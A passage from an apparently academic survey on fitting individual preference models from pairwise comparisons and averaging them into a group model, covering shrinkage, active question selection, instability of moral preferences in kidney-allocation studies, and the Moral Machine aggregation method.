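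The simulated results overstate how well the method works. Each simulated user is a weighted combination of ten existing reward models, so the method's central assumption holds by construction. Each comparison is also between the user's favourite and least favourite of eight responses, which is about the easiest comparison possible. Accuracy on real people is between about 67% and 71%.

The PRISM result is harder to interpret. Four answers add ten points there, while 50 answers add between two and six on the Reddit data, yet four two-way answers can distinguish at most 16 kinds of people. Some of the gain may come from a better common basis rather than from the answers, and the comparison with a pooled model doesn't separate the two. The answers do contribute something, since accuracy rose steadily with their number. On PRISM, the method from *PAL* predicted 70.8% of new choices by people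 in the training set but only 59.0% of choices by newcomers, fewer than the pooled model. Variational preference learning, which uses a network to compress a person's answers into a code, predicted 58.2% for newcomers.

Barreto and colleagues used only simulated raters in their main tests, each of whom liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. Their model did not have access to this list. After ten answers it predicted about 70% of a new rater's choices. After 30 it had adapted well, and further answers helped only slightly. Two language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance with the same ten answers in their prompts, though later models may do better.

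Their theory also bounds the gap between a given model's error on the training answers and its error in the whole population. With a fixed number of raters, more answers from each lower this bound only to a certain floor, because they reveal nothing about people outside the group. Adding raters brings it down to zero. For a fixed total number of answers, the bound is lowest when every answer comes from a different rater. But a low bound does not guarantee that training can find individual differences. It could not find them from one answer per rater, because disagreement between people would look the same as noise.

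Shenfeld and colleagues estimate that 10 to 20 well-chosen questions are enough for a new person. In their trial with real users, responses tailored to the individual beat GPT-4o's default responses 67% of the time. This figure measures satisfaction with the output rather than accuracy in predicting choices. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, also learn a common starting point for the coefficients. They then adjust a new person's coefficients in a few steps to fit her answers. Taking only a few steps keeps the coefficients close to the starting point, which has much the same effect as shrinkage. Cai, Li and colleagues report better predictions from few answers than earlier methods gave.

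Most of this evidence still comes from artificial users. The three benchmarks in *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), all widely used in earlier work, construct or simulate their users' preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls evaluating individual preference models an open challenge. Even the better accuracy figures for real people are far below the roughly 90% that individual models reached in Lee and colleagues' food donation project, where people answered up to 100 questions about six known features.

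### Choosing the next question

If a person will only answer a dozen questions, it matters which ones. Active learning picks each question in the light of the answers so far. For the logit, the information already collected about θ is

$$H = \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\,d_j d_j^{\top} + \beta I,$$

where d<sub>j</sub> is the difference between the two alternatives in question j, p<sub>j</sub> the modelled chance of her answer, and β the strength of the penalty or prior. The variance of the predicted score difference in a new question d is then about d<sup>⊤</sup>H<sup>−1</sup>d. Shenfeld and colleagues ask the question for which this is largest.

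The dispatcher has answered ten questions about distance and ten about poverty. Without a penalty, the variance is 0.625 for another one-mile question and 0.417 for another ten-point poverty question. For a choice between a pantry one mile nearer and one with a poverty rate 20 points higher, it is 0.625 + 4 × 0.417 = 2.29. The previous section found an interval of 8% to 97% for this trade-off. Asking the dispatcher about this trade-off once would reduce the variance to 1.50, while an eleventh question about distance alone would reduce it only to 2.23.

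The rule needs a limit on the size of the differences, since otherwise it always favours the most extreme pair. Shenfeld and colleagues find the direction in which the coefficients are least certain and have a language model write one response that lies in that direction and one that lies in the opposite direction. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies a related idea to robots that learn from people. It uses statistical patterns in a person's earlier teaching to detect features whose weights are still uncertain, and directs her attention to those features in the questions.

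A prediction of 50% can also arise in two ways. The person may be indifferent under every plausible weight vector θ, in which case her answer would be random and reveal nothing about θ. Or half of the plausible weight vectors may give a 90% chance of one answer and the other half a 10% chance, in which case her answer would provide 0.53 bits of information about θ, slightly over half the maximum for a yes-or-no answer. Bayesian active learning selects questions of the second kind. A simpler method, which picks the pair with the most nearly equal scores, doesn't distinguish between the two.

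### When moral preferences move

These calculations assume that θ stays constant and that the model has the right form. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested what happens when neither assumption holds. They simulated people with linear preferences over 3 to 15 features, asked each one 5 to 50 questions, and compared the Bayesian method and the simpler one against choosing questions at random. They scored each method by the share of 1,000 further comparisons that the fitted model predicted correctly.

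Both active methods beat random questions until the simulated people changed their preferences partway through, for instance by dropping all considerations except the most important one. With five features, the Bayesian method usually beat random questions again within 10 to 20 questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse, because they had chosen their earlier questions to refine weights that the person no longer held.

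The effect of noise depended on its source. When noise affected only the final answer, as in a random utility model, the Bayesian method kept its advantage even at high noise levels. When the weights themselves varied from question to question, actively chosen questions had almost no advantage. They also helped little when people followed if-then rules or relied on features missing from the model, because a linear model cannot represent such preferences, whichever questions are asked.

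Real people seem to show some of the troublesome patterns. Keswani and colleagues cite a kidney allocation study in which participants answered 60 comparisons a day for ten days. For many, the fitted weights changed considerably between sessions, and on certain repeated questions they gave a different answer from their usual one 10% to 18% of the time. Keswani and colleagues call for experiments that ask people both active and random questions, since their own results come only from simulations. A cautious designer could mix some random questions in with the active ones and repeat a few early questions later to check whether the answers have changed.

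### Who pays for the borrowing

Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average. With the dispatcher's figures, it reduces the expected squared error of a weight from 0.625 to 0.18 across the population. It helps people near the mean most, but it makes estimates less accurate for anyone more than about 2.1 standard deviations away, which is one person in 30 if the population is normal.

In the pantry example, this can change the collective decision. The volunteer and the donor each have weights of (−1, 0.1), and the pantry director has (−1, 0.4). Suppose the charity has estimated its population distribution from several hundred volunteers with average weights of (−1, 0.1), and only the weight on poverty is uncertain. If the director's few answers count for 29% of the estimate, as the dispatcher's did, her estimated weight on poverty is 0.186. Her estimated weights then put the pantries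 in the order B, A, C, D, although she ranks A last. A now wins the Borda count by 8 points to 7, whereas B won by 7 to 6 with her true ranking. Averaging the three weight vectors also picks A instead of B.

Pulling individual estimates towards the population mean affects an average less when the population consists of the same people whose models are being averaged. If all of them answer equally informative questions, the pulls cancel out and the average weight vector does not change. The result of a vote can still change, because it depends on how each model ranks the alternatives. If some people answer fewer questions than others, their estimates move further towards the mean, and someone who answers none is treated as an average person.

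Shared-basis models can fail to represent unusual preferences at an earlier stage, when the basis is learned. A feature that matters to only a few of the original raters adds little to the overall fit, so it may never enter the basis. If it doesn't, a newcomer who cares about that feature cannot add it, however many questions they answer. Bose and colleagues also require the coefficients to be non-negative and sum to one, so each new person's reward function is a weighted average of the existing ones.

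Cai and colleagues acknowledge that training that weights all users equally often neglects people with unusual needs, because fitting the majority reduces the total error more. They give extra weight to the users whose answers the model predicts worst. This can protect a minority with firm views, but it also gives extra weight to people who click carelessly, whose answers are also hard to predict. A population distribution with several centres would pull the director towards other directors instead of towards the volunteers, if the data contain enough directors to form a group. If she is the only one, the remedy is to ask her more questions.

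## What a forced choice between two options leaves out

Asking a person more questions makes θ more accurate only if she has stable weights for the features she sees. Researchers have tested this assumption most closely with kidney transplants, by asking participants to read about two fictional patients and choose which one should get the only available kidney. The answers depart from a weighted sum in several ways, and a choice model treats most of these departures as noise.

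### The same question twenty times

The daily kidney comparisons mentioned in the previous section come from two studies in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024). The studies recruited 30 and 82 people, and the analysis covered the 19 and 52 who gave at least half of the 600 answers requested over the ten days. Every session repeated the same six questions, with the patients' sides and the order of the features shuffled. In the second study, each of the six appeared twice per session, so up to 20 times in all. Three were easy, with almost everyone choosing the same patient, and three divided the participants.

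In the second study, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the easy questions and 86% to 88% of the time on the divisive ones. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six questions. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will give the same answer on two randomly chosen occasions only 76% of the time. The share of usual answers also overstates consistency, since a person who tossed a fair coin all 20 times would still score about 59% on average.

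Boerstler and colleagues fitted a logit model to each participant and found that on the divisive questions, people were less consistent when the two patients' scores were closer together (a rank correlation of 0.54). This closeness seems to explain the inconsistency better than haste or the number of differences between the patients. On one divisive question, answers that went against a person's usual choice took longer on average (13.7 seconds) than their usual answers (9.1 seconds), and one easy question had patients who differed on all five features.

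A random utility model predicts that people will waver on close calls, so wavering is no evidence against the model. It still makes preferences harder to learn, because close calls reveal the most about a person's trade-offs.

### Noise or a change of mind

It is harder to tell whether the weights themselves change. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions on all 5.76 million possible pairs. Two logit models of the same person agreed on 83% of pairs on average, and models of different people agreed on 78%. They also simulated participants who applied a fixed priority order without error. Models fitted to different sessions of these simulated answers agreed on 89% of pairs. Boerstler and colleagues take the lower agreement for real participants as evidence that people change how they decide.

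That inference is weak, because a person with constant weights and noisy answers would also fall short of 89%. The small gap between 83% and 78% is also less alarming than it looks, because each model in the same-person comparison used only one session's 60 answers, while the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and so contained less error.

Better evidence comes from a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, in which Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) invited people to five sessions of 60 comparisons between patients, each described by eight features. Of 1,410 participants, they analysed the 404 who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. These participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. Models fitted to different sessions also agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Noise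 alone would reduce agreement equally for neighbouring and distant sessions, so at least some participants' preferences had changed.

Some participants' models came to rely on fewer features, while others fluctuated without a clear direction. Prediction errors were 5% to 16% higher for participants with unstable answers and models, and grew over time. A designer would want to follow a considered change of mind and ignore changes caused by fatigue, but relying on fewer features could be a sign of either.

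Fitting one model to all of a person's answers can hide a change in how she answers over time. Suppose a dispatcher picks the nearer pantry in nine of ten comparisons in the first week and five of ten in the second. Her logit weight on distance is 2.20 in the first week and zero in the second, but a fit to all 20 answers gives 0.85. A dispatcher who picks the nearer pantry in seven of ten comparisons in both weeks gets the same estimate.

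### Which features are on the screen

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney allocation. Before showing them any patient descriptions, the interviewers asked which features should count, and almost everyone mentioned age unprompted. The descriptions gave the years of life each patient would gain, but not the patient's age. Participants disagreed about whether to consider dependents, criminal records and past drinking, and most wanted to ignore how many hours a week a patient could work.

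When a relevant feature is missing, people may guess. Two interviewees said that dependents matter only if they are young, and would guess the dependents' ages from the patient's age. Four wanted more information before making a firm judgement. If someone guesses differently on different days, her answers vary even though her values don't. If she always guesses the same way, the guess biases θ. For example, a dispatcher who cares about refrigeration but sees only poverty rates might assume that pantries in poor areas have no refrigerators. Her fitted weight on poverty will then be too low, and the model will penalise poor areas even where the pantries have refrigerators.

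Including a feature in a comparison can also lead people to use it in decisions where they think it has no place. One interviewee had said that working hours shouldn't matter, but was then drawn to them in a comparison as a sign of quality of life. Almost all the interviewees rejected race, gender and religion as criteria. If a questionnaire shows such a feature anyway, the fit gives it whatever weight best reproduces the answers, even one the person would reject. The designer can set that weight to zero afterwards, but doing so overrides the answers and needs a justification from outside the data.

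In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) caution against using their fitted weights in a real exchange, partly because they tested too few values of age and the other features. Comparisons using only two ages can't show whether priority declines steadily with age or drops suddenly at 65. They also want whoever sets the priorities to have access to expert advice, for instance on the prognosis of a patient whose skin cancer is in remission. Without that advice, the weight on cancer partly measures respondents' beliefs about the disease.

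### Thresholds and priority orders

Half of the 20 interviewees used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Some asked only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. Some had heard that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average, and counted waiting time only once it reached that range. Others ignored small differences, or gave each patient a point for every feature in their favour.

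A weighted sum can represent a strict priority order. If four features each take the values 0, 1 and 2, weights of 27, 9, 3 and 1 reproduce the order exactly, because the lower three features can add at most 26 points together. But one interviewee looked first at years of life gained and considered dependents only if the years were close, say no more than five years apart.

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
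|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 2 |
| Q | 14 | 1 |
| R | 18 | 0 |

P beats Q because their years are close and P has more dependents. Q beats R for the same reason. R beats P because a gap of eight years is not close. No score, linear or otherwise, can put P above Q, Q above R and R above P. Under a random utility model, at least one of these answers must therefore count as a mistake, although the person followed her rule every time.

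Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, propose a model with two stages. The first edits each feature according to a rule learned from the person's answers, and the second compares the edited features. With a Bradley–Terry comparison in the second stage, the model is

$$\ln\frac{P(x \succ z)}{P(z \succ x)} = \sum_i \big[g_i(x_i) - g_i(z_i)\big],$$

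where g<sub>i</sub> is the editing rule for feature i. The ordinary logit is the special case g<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>) = θ<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>. A person who asks only whether a patient has dependents has a g<sub>i</sub> that jumps between zero and one and is flat from there. The rule for one feature may also depend on the patient's other features, which covers people who count dependents only when the patient is young.

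Cousins and colleagues report that the model predicts kidney decisions at least as well as earlier ones, and people can inspect its rules. This version still gives each patient a single score, so it cannot reproduce the cycle of P, Q and R. Like other flexible models, it also takes more answers to fit than a weighted sum, unless the modeller restricts the editing rules to a few simple shapes.

### Torn or indifferent

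One interviewee had to choose between a patient with a dependent who would gain 10 years and a patient without dependents who would gain 20. The interviewee chose the first and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, searched the 20 interview transcripts for signs of indecision, such as hedging and going back and forth. They found at least one sign in 18 transcripts, and 8 had signs in two or more of the three comparisons. A logit model gives such a choice a probability near 50%, as it does a choice between two nearly identical patients.

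Flanigan and Si propose a model that separates the two situations. It assumes that a person has several priorities, whose weights θ<sub>j</sub> are non-negative and sum to one. In the simplest version each priority concerns one feature, on a scale from 0 to 1 where more is better. The model adds up the case for x and the case for z separately:

$$s_x = \sum_j \theta_j \max(x_j - z_j,\, 0), \qquad s_z = \sum_j \theta_j \max(z_j - x_j,\, 0).$$

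A random utility model uses only the difference s<sub>x</sub> − s<sub>z</sub>, which equals θ·(x − z). The new model also uses the sum s<sub>x</sub> + s<sub>z</sub>, which measures how much is at stake. If the sum is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If the sum reaches the threshold but the difference is less than a set fraction of the sum, she is in conflict. Otherwise she has a preference, which she reports with some noise. The following example has two equally weighted priorities, and the threshold and the fraction are both 0.25. The logit column shows the difference multiplied by 10, as in Flanigan and Si's simulations.

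| x's lead on features 1 and 2 | Case for x | Case for z | Logit chance of x | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.04, −0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 50% | Indifferent |
| +0.8, −0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 50% | In conflict |
| +0.8, −0.2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 95% | Prefers x |

A forced choice makes people in the first two states pick an option, and they may not pick at random. Flanigan and Si simulated 40 people with different weights on five features and fitted an ordinary logit model to their forced answers. They then used each fitted model to choose among five candidates, and measured the loss as a share of the difference in utility between the best and worst candidates.

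| How an undecided person chooses | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows her most important decisive feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like herself | 2.6% | 39% |

The errors in the fitted weights were larger than the average losses suggest, at 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Most decisions stay the same despite these errors, but a charity would mislead people if it published the weights as a statement of what its volunteers value.

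One remedy is to let people answer "I can't decide". In simulations with both thresholds at 0.4, a learner that used this answer brought the total error in the weights below 0.05 after about 25 questions and to 0.014 after 100, compared with 0.34 after 100 for a learner that discarded undecided answers. Forcing a choice gave an error of 0.16, even when the simulated people resolved their indecision exactly as the logit model assumes. Undecided answers help because they can bound θ from both above and below, whereas a choice of x shows only that the case for x is probably stronger. Asking people whether they were indifferent or in conflict added almost nothing.

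However, the simulated people reported their indecision accurately, while real people might say they are undecided to save effort. The program also selected its questions actively, which probably made the third answer more useful. At the highest thresholds, where people were undecided about most questions, idealised forced answers worked better.

### Priorities about the whole rule

Some priorities concern the overall pattern of decisions. A volunteer may want every pantry to get something over the month, and no single donation can satisfy or violate that wish. The full version of Flanigan and Si's model therefore gives each priority a utility for every possible decision rule, meaning a complete plan for what to do in each case.

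To answer a question about one donation, the person has to reduce such a priority to a view about that donation. The model holds the outcomes of all other donations fixed and calculates how much the priority gains if this one goes to x instead of z. It repeats this for every possible set of outcomes for the other donations and combines the gains into one number, for instance by averaging. This number replaces x<sub>j</sub> − z<sub>j</sub> in the formulas above. If the gain is the same whatever happens to the other donations, the priority is perfectly separable and averaging loses no information. Flanigan and Si prove that random utility models based on scores correspond exactly to the case in which all priorities are perfectly separable and both thresholds are zero.

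Suppose there are two donations and two pantries, A and B, and the volunteer wants both pantries to get something. Sending one donation to A fulfils her wish if the other goes to B, a gain of 1, and defeats it if the other also goes to A, a loss of 1. The average is zero, and the same is true for B. Any other method that treats all the possibilities alike also favours neither pantry. Flanigan and Si prove that in this case comparisons of single decisions cannot reveal the weight of this priority, even if the researcher has unlimited answers and knows that the priority exists.

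In a version of their example, the volunteer puts a weight of 0.9 on both pantries getting something and 0.1 on sending food to A, which a friend runs. Her answers reflect only the friendship, so the fitted model predicts them perfectly but sends both donations to A. By her own weights, that plan scores 0.10, while sending one donation to each pantry would score 0.95.

Other priorities affect people's answers, but a standard model misrepresents them. Suppose a donor wants two equal donations of food to be split 55% to A and 45% to B, and judges the result by its squared distance from these shares. Compared with sending a donation to B, sending it to A reduces that distance by 0.60 if the other donation goes to B and increases it by 0.40 if the other goes to A. If both cases are equally likely, A is the better choice on average, so the donor picks A for each donation. A model fitted to these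 answers sends everything to A, although the donor wanted a nearly even split.

A choice between two options completely hides people's concern for the overall pattern only if they treat all possibilities in other decisions alike. Someone who knows that A got yesterday's donation, for example, will favour B today. Lee and colleagues' food donation project included the time since a pantry's last donation among its six features, which brought part of the overall pattern into each question. This works only for concerns that the designer has foreseen.

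Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to explain in words what a rule should achieve and why they chose as they did. A researcher would translate each stated priority into a utility function and use the comparisons only to estimate the weights. This could work for the donor, because the 55% target affects the donor's answers. The researcher would also have to ask the volunteer about whole rules, for instance by having her choose between two monthly delivery schedules. Flanigan and Si have not tested the method on people, and its results would depend heavily on how the researcher translates words into functions.

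### The case for a weighted sum

Linear models have worked well in practice. The food donation project reached its roughly 90% accuracy with only six weights per person. In the kidney data, Boerstler and colleagues found that adding each patient's raw feature values to the differences did not improve the fit. Their logit models from different sessions also agreed with each other slightly more often (83%) than random forests did (80%). Random forests combine many decision trees, so they can express more rules than a linear model, but with 60 answers this flexibility also makes them fit more noise.

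Keswani and colleagues showed their interviewees five descriptions of decision strategies, and many chose a weighted sum (weighing the features and adding up the results) as the closest to their own, though they could give only relative weights. With a short list of weights, a stakeholder who sees a positive weight on working hours can also object that it shouldn't be there, whereas a neural network has no single number to object to.

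The food donation project's accuracy may also be close to the highest possible. If people give their usual answer to hard questions only 86% to 88% of the time, no model can predict those answers more reliably. But a high average may come mostly from easy questions, on which a person's actual rule and its linear approximation agree. Accuracy also can't show whether a model captures priorities about the whole rule, since the volunteer's model predicts every answer and still sends all the food to her friend. Interviews with a few participants can reveal both problems before the questionnaire is final, when it is still easy to add a threshold or a feature for past deliveries.

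## Averaging individual models into one

Weighted sums are also easy to average. The average of many weight vectors is another weight vector, which Noothigattu and colleagues use as their summary model. They derive it as the solution to an approximation problem, and the way they set up that problem explains what the average leaves out.

### The target and its substitute

Each voter's probit model assigns a probability to every possible ranking of a set of alternatives. Averaging these probabilities over all voters gives the mean profile. For example, if two voters' models assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to a ranking, its share in their mean profile is 0.5. Every voter counts equally, however strong her preferences. Ideally, the summary model's profile would be as close as possible to the mean profile for any set of alternatives.

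Noothigattu and colleagues state this goal but don't solve for it, because the probit model has no explicit formula for the probability of a whole ranking. They compare utilities instead. Voter i's utility for alternative x is her score θ<sub>i</sub>·x plus normal noise with variance ½. They average this utility over the N voters and look for the summary weights θ whose utility for x is closest to that average.

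Their measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two probability densities p and q it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \int p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}\,dt,$$

which is the average, over outcomes drawn from p, of the logarithm of p's density divided by q's. The divergence is zero if p and q are identical and positive otherwise.

Here p describes the voters' average utility for x and q the summary model's utility for x. Averaging N independent noise terms cancels most of the noise, so p is normal with variance 1/(2N). Its mean is θ̄·x, where θ̄ is the plain average of the voters' weight vectors. The summary's utility is normal with mean θ·x and variance ½. Putting both into the formula gives

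$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac12\ln N + \tfrac{1}{2N} - \tfrac12 + \big(\bar\theta\cdot x - \theta\cdot x\big)^2.$$

The summary weights θ appear only in the last term, which is zero when θ = θ̄. The same vector θ̄ is therefore best for every alternative x.

### The same minimum for agreement and conflict

The voters' weights also appear only in the last term, as an average. Once θ equals θ̄, the rest of the formula depends only on the number of voters. For 1.3 million voters it comes to about 6.5, whether they all have the same weights or half of them want the exact opposite of what the other half wants. The summary model reproduces the mean profile perfectly when the voters are identical but can be badly wrong when they are opposed, and the designer can't tell from the minimum which is the case.

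This happens because the average of all voters' utilities is not the same as the utility of a voter picked at random. Suppose there is one feature, x = 1, and half the voters have a weight of +2 and half a weight of −2. The average utility is close to zero, while a random voter's utility is usually near +2 or −2. If p described the random voter's utility, the minimum divergence would be zero for identical voters and about 3.3 for this split population. The solution would stay the same, though, because the mean weight vector also minimises this divergence as long as the summary's noise has a fixed variance of ½.

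### Swap dominance

A voting rule still has to pick a winner from the summary model's profile, which covers 3,628,800 rankings if there are ten alternatives. Noothigattu and colleagues avoid this calculation by proving that the highest-scoring alternative always wins or ties. The proof depends on a relation they call swap dominance. Alternative a swap-dominates b in a profile if every ranking that places a above b has at least as large a share as the same ranking with a and b swapped.

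Neither pantry A nor pantry B dominates the other in the profile of the three people deciding about the food donation. The ranking A, B, C, D has a share of two thirds, and exchanging A and B gives B, A, C, D, which nobody holds, so this comparison favours A. But the ranking B, C, D, A has a share of one third, and exchanging the same two pantries gives A, C, D, B, which nobody holds, so this comparison favours B. Because neither pantry dominates, majority voting and the Borda count can disagree.

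A probit summary never produces this kind of conflict. Suppose a has a higher score than b, and take any two utility values u and v with u above v. The noise is independent and has the same distribution for both alternatives. It is therefore more likely that a gets u and b gets v than the other way round, by a factor of

$$e^{\,2(u-v)(\theta\cdot a-\theta\cdot b)},$$

which is greater than one. Adding up over all the utilities that produce a given ranking shows that a swap-dominates b. The same holds for the Plackett–Luce model, which adds independent Gumbel noise to every score and so extends the logit from pairs to whole rankings.

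The other half of the proof shows that if a swap-dominates b, a monotonic and neutral voting rule picks a whenever it picks b. Suppose instead that the rule picks b and rejects a. Wherever a ranking with a above b has a larger share than the same ranking with a and b exchanged, exchange a and b in the surplus. This moves b up and a down, so a monotonic rule, which never harms an alternative for moving up, must still pick b and reject a. But the result is the original profile with the names a and b exchanged, so a neutral rule, which treats alternatives alike, must now pick a and reject b, which is a contradiction. The highest-scoring alternative swap-dominates all the others, so it is always among the winners.

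The theorem allows ties, which can still cause instability in profiles that don't come from a probit or Plackett–Luce model. Noothigattu and colleagues construct a profile with three alternatives in which a swap-dominates b but each gets 45% of the first places, so they tie under a rule that counts only first places. Without the third alternative, a wins by 55% to 45%. The Borda count avoids this problem because its winners never include an alternative that another one strictly dominates. So does Copeland's rule, which counts how many others an alternative beats in pairwise majority votes.

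### One voter against two

With only two alternatives, the mean profile is easy to calculate, so the summary model, which uses the voters' average weights, can be checked against this original target. For example, three voters with weights of +4, −1 and −1 on a single feature have an average weight of +0.67. If alternative x has one more unit of the feature than z, the first voter chooses x almost every time, and the others each choose it 16% of the time. The mean of the three probabilities is 44%, so z wins in the mean profile. The summary model gives x a 75% chance and picks it, although two of the three voters prefer z.

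The result depends on how far apart the alternatives are:

| x's lead on the feature | Share for x, mean profile | Share for x, summary model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 63% |
| 1 | 44% | 75% |
| 3 | 33% | 98% |

When the lead is small, noise decides most answers, and each voter's chance of choosing x moves away from 50% roughly in proportion to her weight. The first voter then counts about four times as much as each of the others, as in the average. When the lead is large, every voter's choice is almost certain, so all voters count equally. No single weight can reproduce this change, because a probit model with one weight keeps x's share on the same side of 50% however large the lead is, while in the mean profile the share crosses 50% as the lead grows.

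*Condorcet Meets Bentham* (Pivato, 2014) gives a general condition under which the two methods agree. It depends on how much more utility each voter gets from x than from z. The average favours x if the mean of these differences is positive, and a majority favours x if their median is positive. The mean and median are never more than one standard deviation apart, so they must have the same sign whenever the mean is more than one standard deviation from zero. In the example, the mean is +0.67, the median is −1 and the standard deviation is 2.36, so the condition is not met.

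Conflicts of this kind are rare in some populations. Pivato proves that if voters' utilities are independent draws from a normal distribution, the mean and the median almost certainly agree on every pair once the population is large. Under different conditions, Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) give a weaker guarantee in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, showing that no rival can defeat the mean voter's favourite if doing so requires a 64% majority. The three voters in the example evidently don't meet those conditions, since two thirds of them prefer z.

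### How the length of a vector affects the average

The first voter's choice wins only because her weight is 4. Scaling every vector to length one changes the weights to +1, −1 and −1 without changing anyone's ranking. The average weight is then −0.33, so z wins.

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) raise this problem in *Policy Aggregation* for systems that add up people's reward functions to find the best policy for the group. Doubling one person's reward function can change the collective policy but not her own best policy, so we can't tell from her behaviour which of the two functions is hers. They also point out that economists and philosophers have long doubted that a universal scale exists for comparing one person's utility with another's. Procaccia also co-authored the averaging proposal.

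The probit assigns each vector a length, but that length reflects consistency as well as strength of preference. Averaging therefore gives more influence to people who answer consistently, whether or not they care more. In the food donation example, the average ranks pantry B first. Suppose the pantry director answered less consistently, so that her fitted weights were (−0.33, 0.13) instead of (−1, 0.4). She would still choose B over A 95% of the time and rank the four pantries in the same order. But the average would become (−0.78, 0.11), which ranks A first.

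Separated answers make this worse, because maximum likelihood then sets no limit on the length. Wang, Liu and colleagues noticed the problem in *Privacy-preserving Crowd-guided AI Decision-making in Ethical Dilemmas* (2019), when they adapted the same averaging method for the Moral Machine. They require the absolute values of each voter's weights to add up to at most a constant B. If a voter's answers are completely separated, her fitted weights always reach that limit. Suppose one voter always picks the alternative with more of a feature, so her weight is B, and two others have weights of −1. The average is then (B − 2)/3, which matches the first voter's preference if B is above 2 and the other two voters' preference if B is between 1 and 2. The outcome therefore depends on a technical setting.

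In Wang and colleagues' system, the cap also reduces the noise needed to protect voters' privacy. They add random noise to the average so that nobody can work out an individual voter's moral views from it. The noise needed depends on how far one voter can move the average, which is at most 2B/N when B is the cap on each vector. A small B therefore allows more accurate results at the same level of privacy, but this doesn't show that it gives each voter the right influence.

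Scaling all vectors to length one, as Feffer and colleagues do, removes the effect of consistency, but it can make the ranking depend on the units of the features, because these affect each vector's length. With poverty in percentage points, the average of the three people's scaled vectors ranks B first. With poverty in units of ten percentage points, it ranks A first, because the poverty weights are larger and make up more of each vector's length. The plain average ranks B first in both cases.

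| Method | Poverty in percentage points | Poverty in tens of points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | B | B |
| Average of vectors of length one | B | A |

Scaling scores instead of weights avoids the dependence on units. In a version that Alamdari and colleagues mention, each person's worst available policy gets 0 and her best gets 1. This method chooses B from the four pantries. But if only A and B are open, each person's scores become 0 and 1, so adding them up amounts to a majority vote, and A wins. Every way of fixing the lengths implies some judgement about how to compare people, and we can't tell from their answers to pairwise comparisons which judgement is right.

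### A middle option that almost nobody ranks first

Giving all vectors the same length does not solve the problem of opposed voters. In the earlier population, half the voters have a weight of +2 and half have −2, so the average weight is zero. If three alternatives have feature values of −1, 0 and +1, the summary model gives them all the same score, and each comes first a third of the time. In the voters' own models, the middle alternative comes first only about 2% of the time.

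| Alternative | First place, mean profile | Last place, mean profile | First or last place, summary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 48.9% | 48.9% | 33.3% each |
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 33.3% each |
| +1 | 48.9% | 48.9% | 33.3% each |

Voting rules give different results on the mean profile. A rule that counts first places picks one of the extremes, a rule that picks the alternative with the fewest last places chooses the middle, and the Borda count gives a three-way tie. In the summary model, all of these rules give a tie. If 501 of every 1,000 voters have the weight +2, the average is +0.004, and the summary model ranks +1 first in every such decision.

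Swap dominance makes the choice of voting rule irrelevant only because the summary model gives every alternative the same amount of noise. This simplification lets the machine skip the election, but it discards information about the spread of opinion. A summary that kept this information would give the two extremes more variable utilities than the middle. The extremes would then get more first places and more last places, and the rules would again produce different results.

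There is a good argument for averaging all the same. If the aim is to maximise average utility, and the lengths of the vectors are comparable, θ̄ contains all the information needed, since the average utility of x is exactly θ̄·x. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, describe the mean as the first moment of the voter distribution and show that goals sensitive to inequality need the second moment too, which reflects how much voters differ. One of these goals subtracts a penalty for spread:

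$$\text{mean}(\theta_i\cdot x) - \alpha\,\text{sd}(\theta_i\cdot x),$$

where sd is the standard deviation across voters and α sets the size of the penalty. For the evenly split population, all three alternatives have a mean of zero, but the standard deviation is 2 for the extremes and 0 for the middle. Any positive α therefore selects the middle option. In the earlier example with weights of +4, −1 and −1 and a lead of one unit, an α above 0.28 is enough to reverse the decision from x to z.

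Averaging is also reasonable if people share the same values and their fitted vectors differ mainly because of error. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that Moral Machine visitors may be poorly informed or answer hastily, but they expect much of this noise to cancel when the models are combined. Errors that many visitors share do not cancel, and neither method described below for checking the average can detect them.

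### The Moral Machine data

The Moral Machine website shows visitors a car with failed brakes and asks which of two groups of characters it should spare. Some dilemmas isolate one contrast, such as old against young or fit against large, while others fill both groups with random characters. The website eventually collected 39.61 million decisions from 4 million people in 233 countries and territories, according to Wang and colleagues. Noothigattu and colleagues published the first results from it, using 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people.

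To test the average, they compared the alternative with the highest score under θ̄ to the Borda winner of the mean profile for each set of alternatives. They estimated the Borda winner by sampling rankings from the individual models. For the real data, they repeatedly picked a visitor at random and drew one ranking from that visitor's model, because calculating 1.3 million profiles would have taken too long.

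| Voters | Features | Alternatives per decision | Same winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 10 | 3 | 96.2% |
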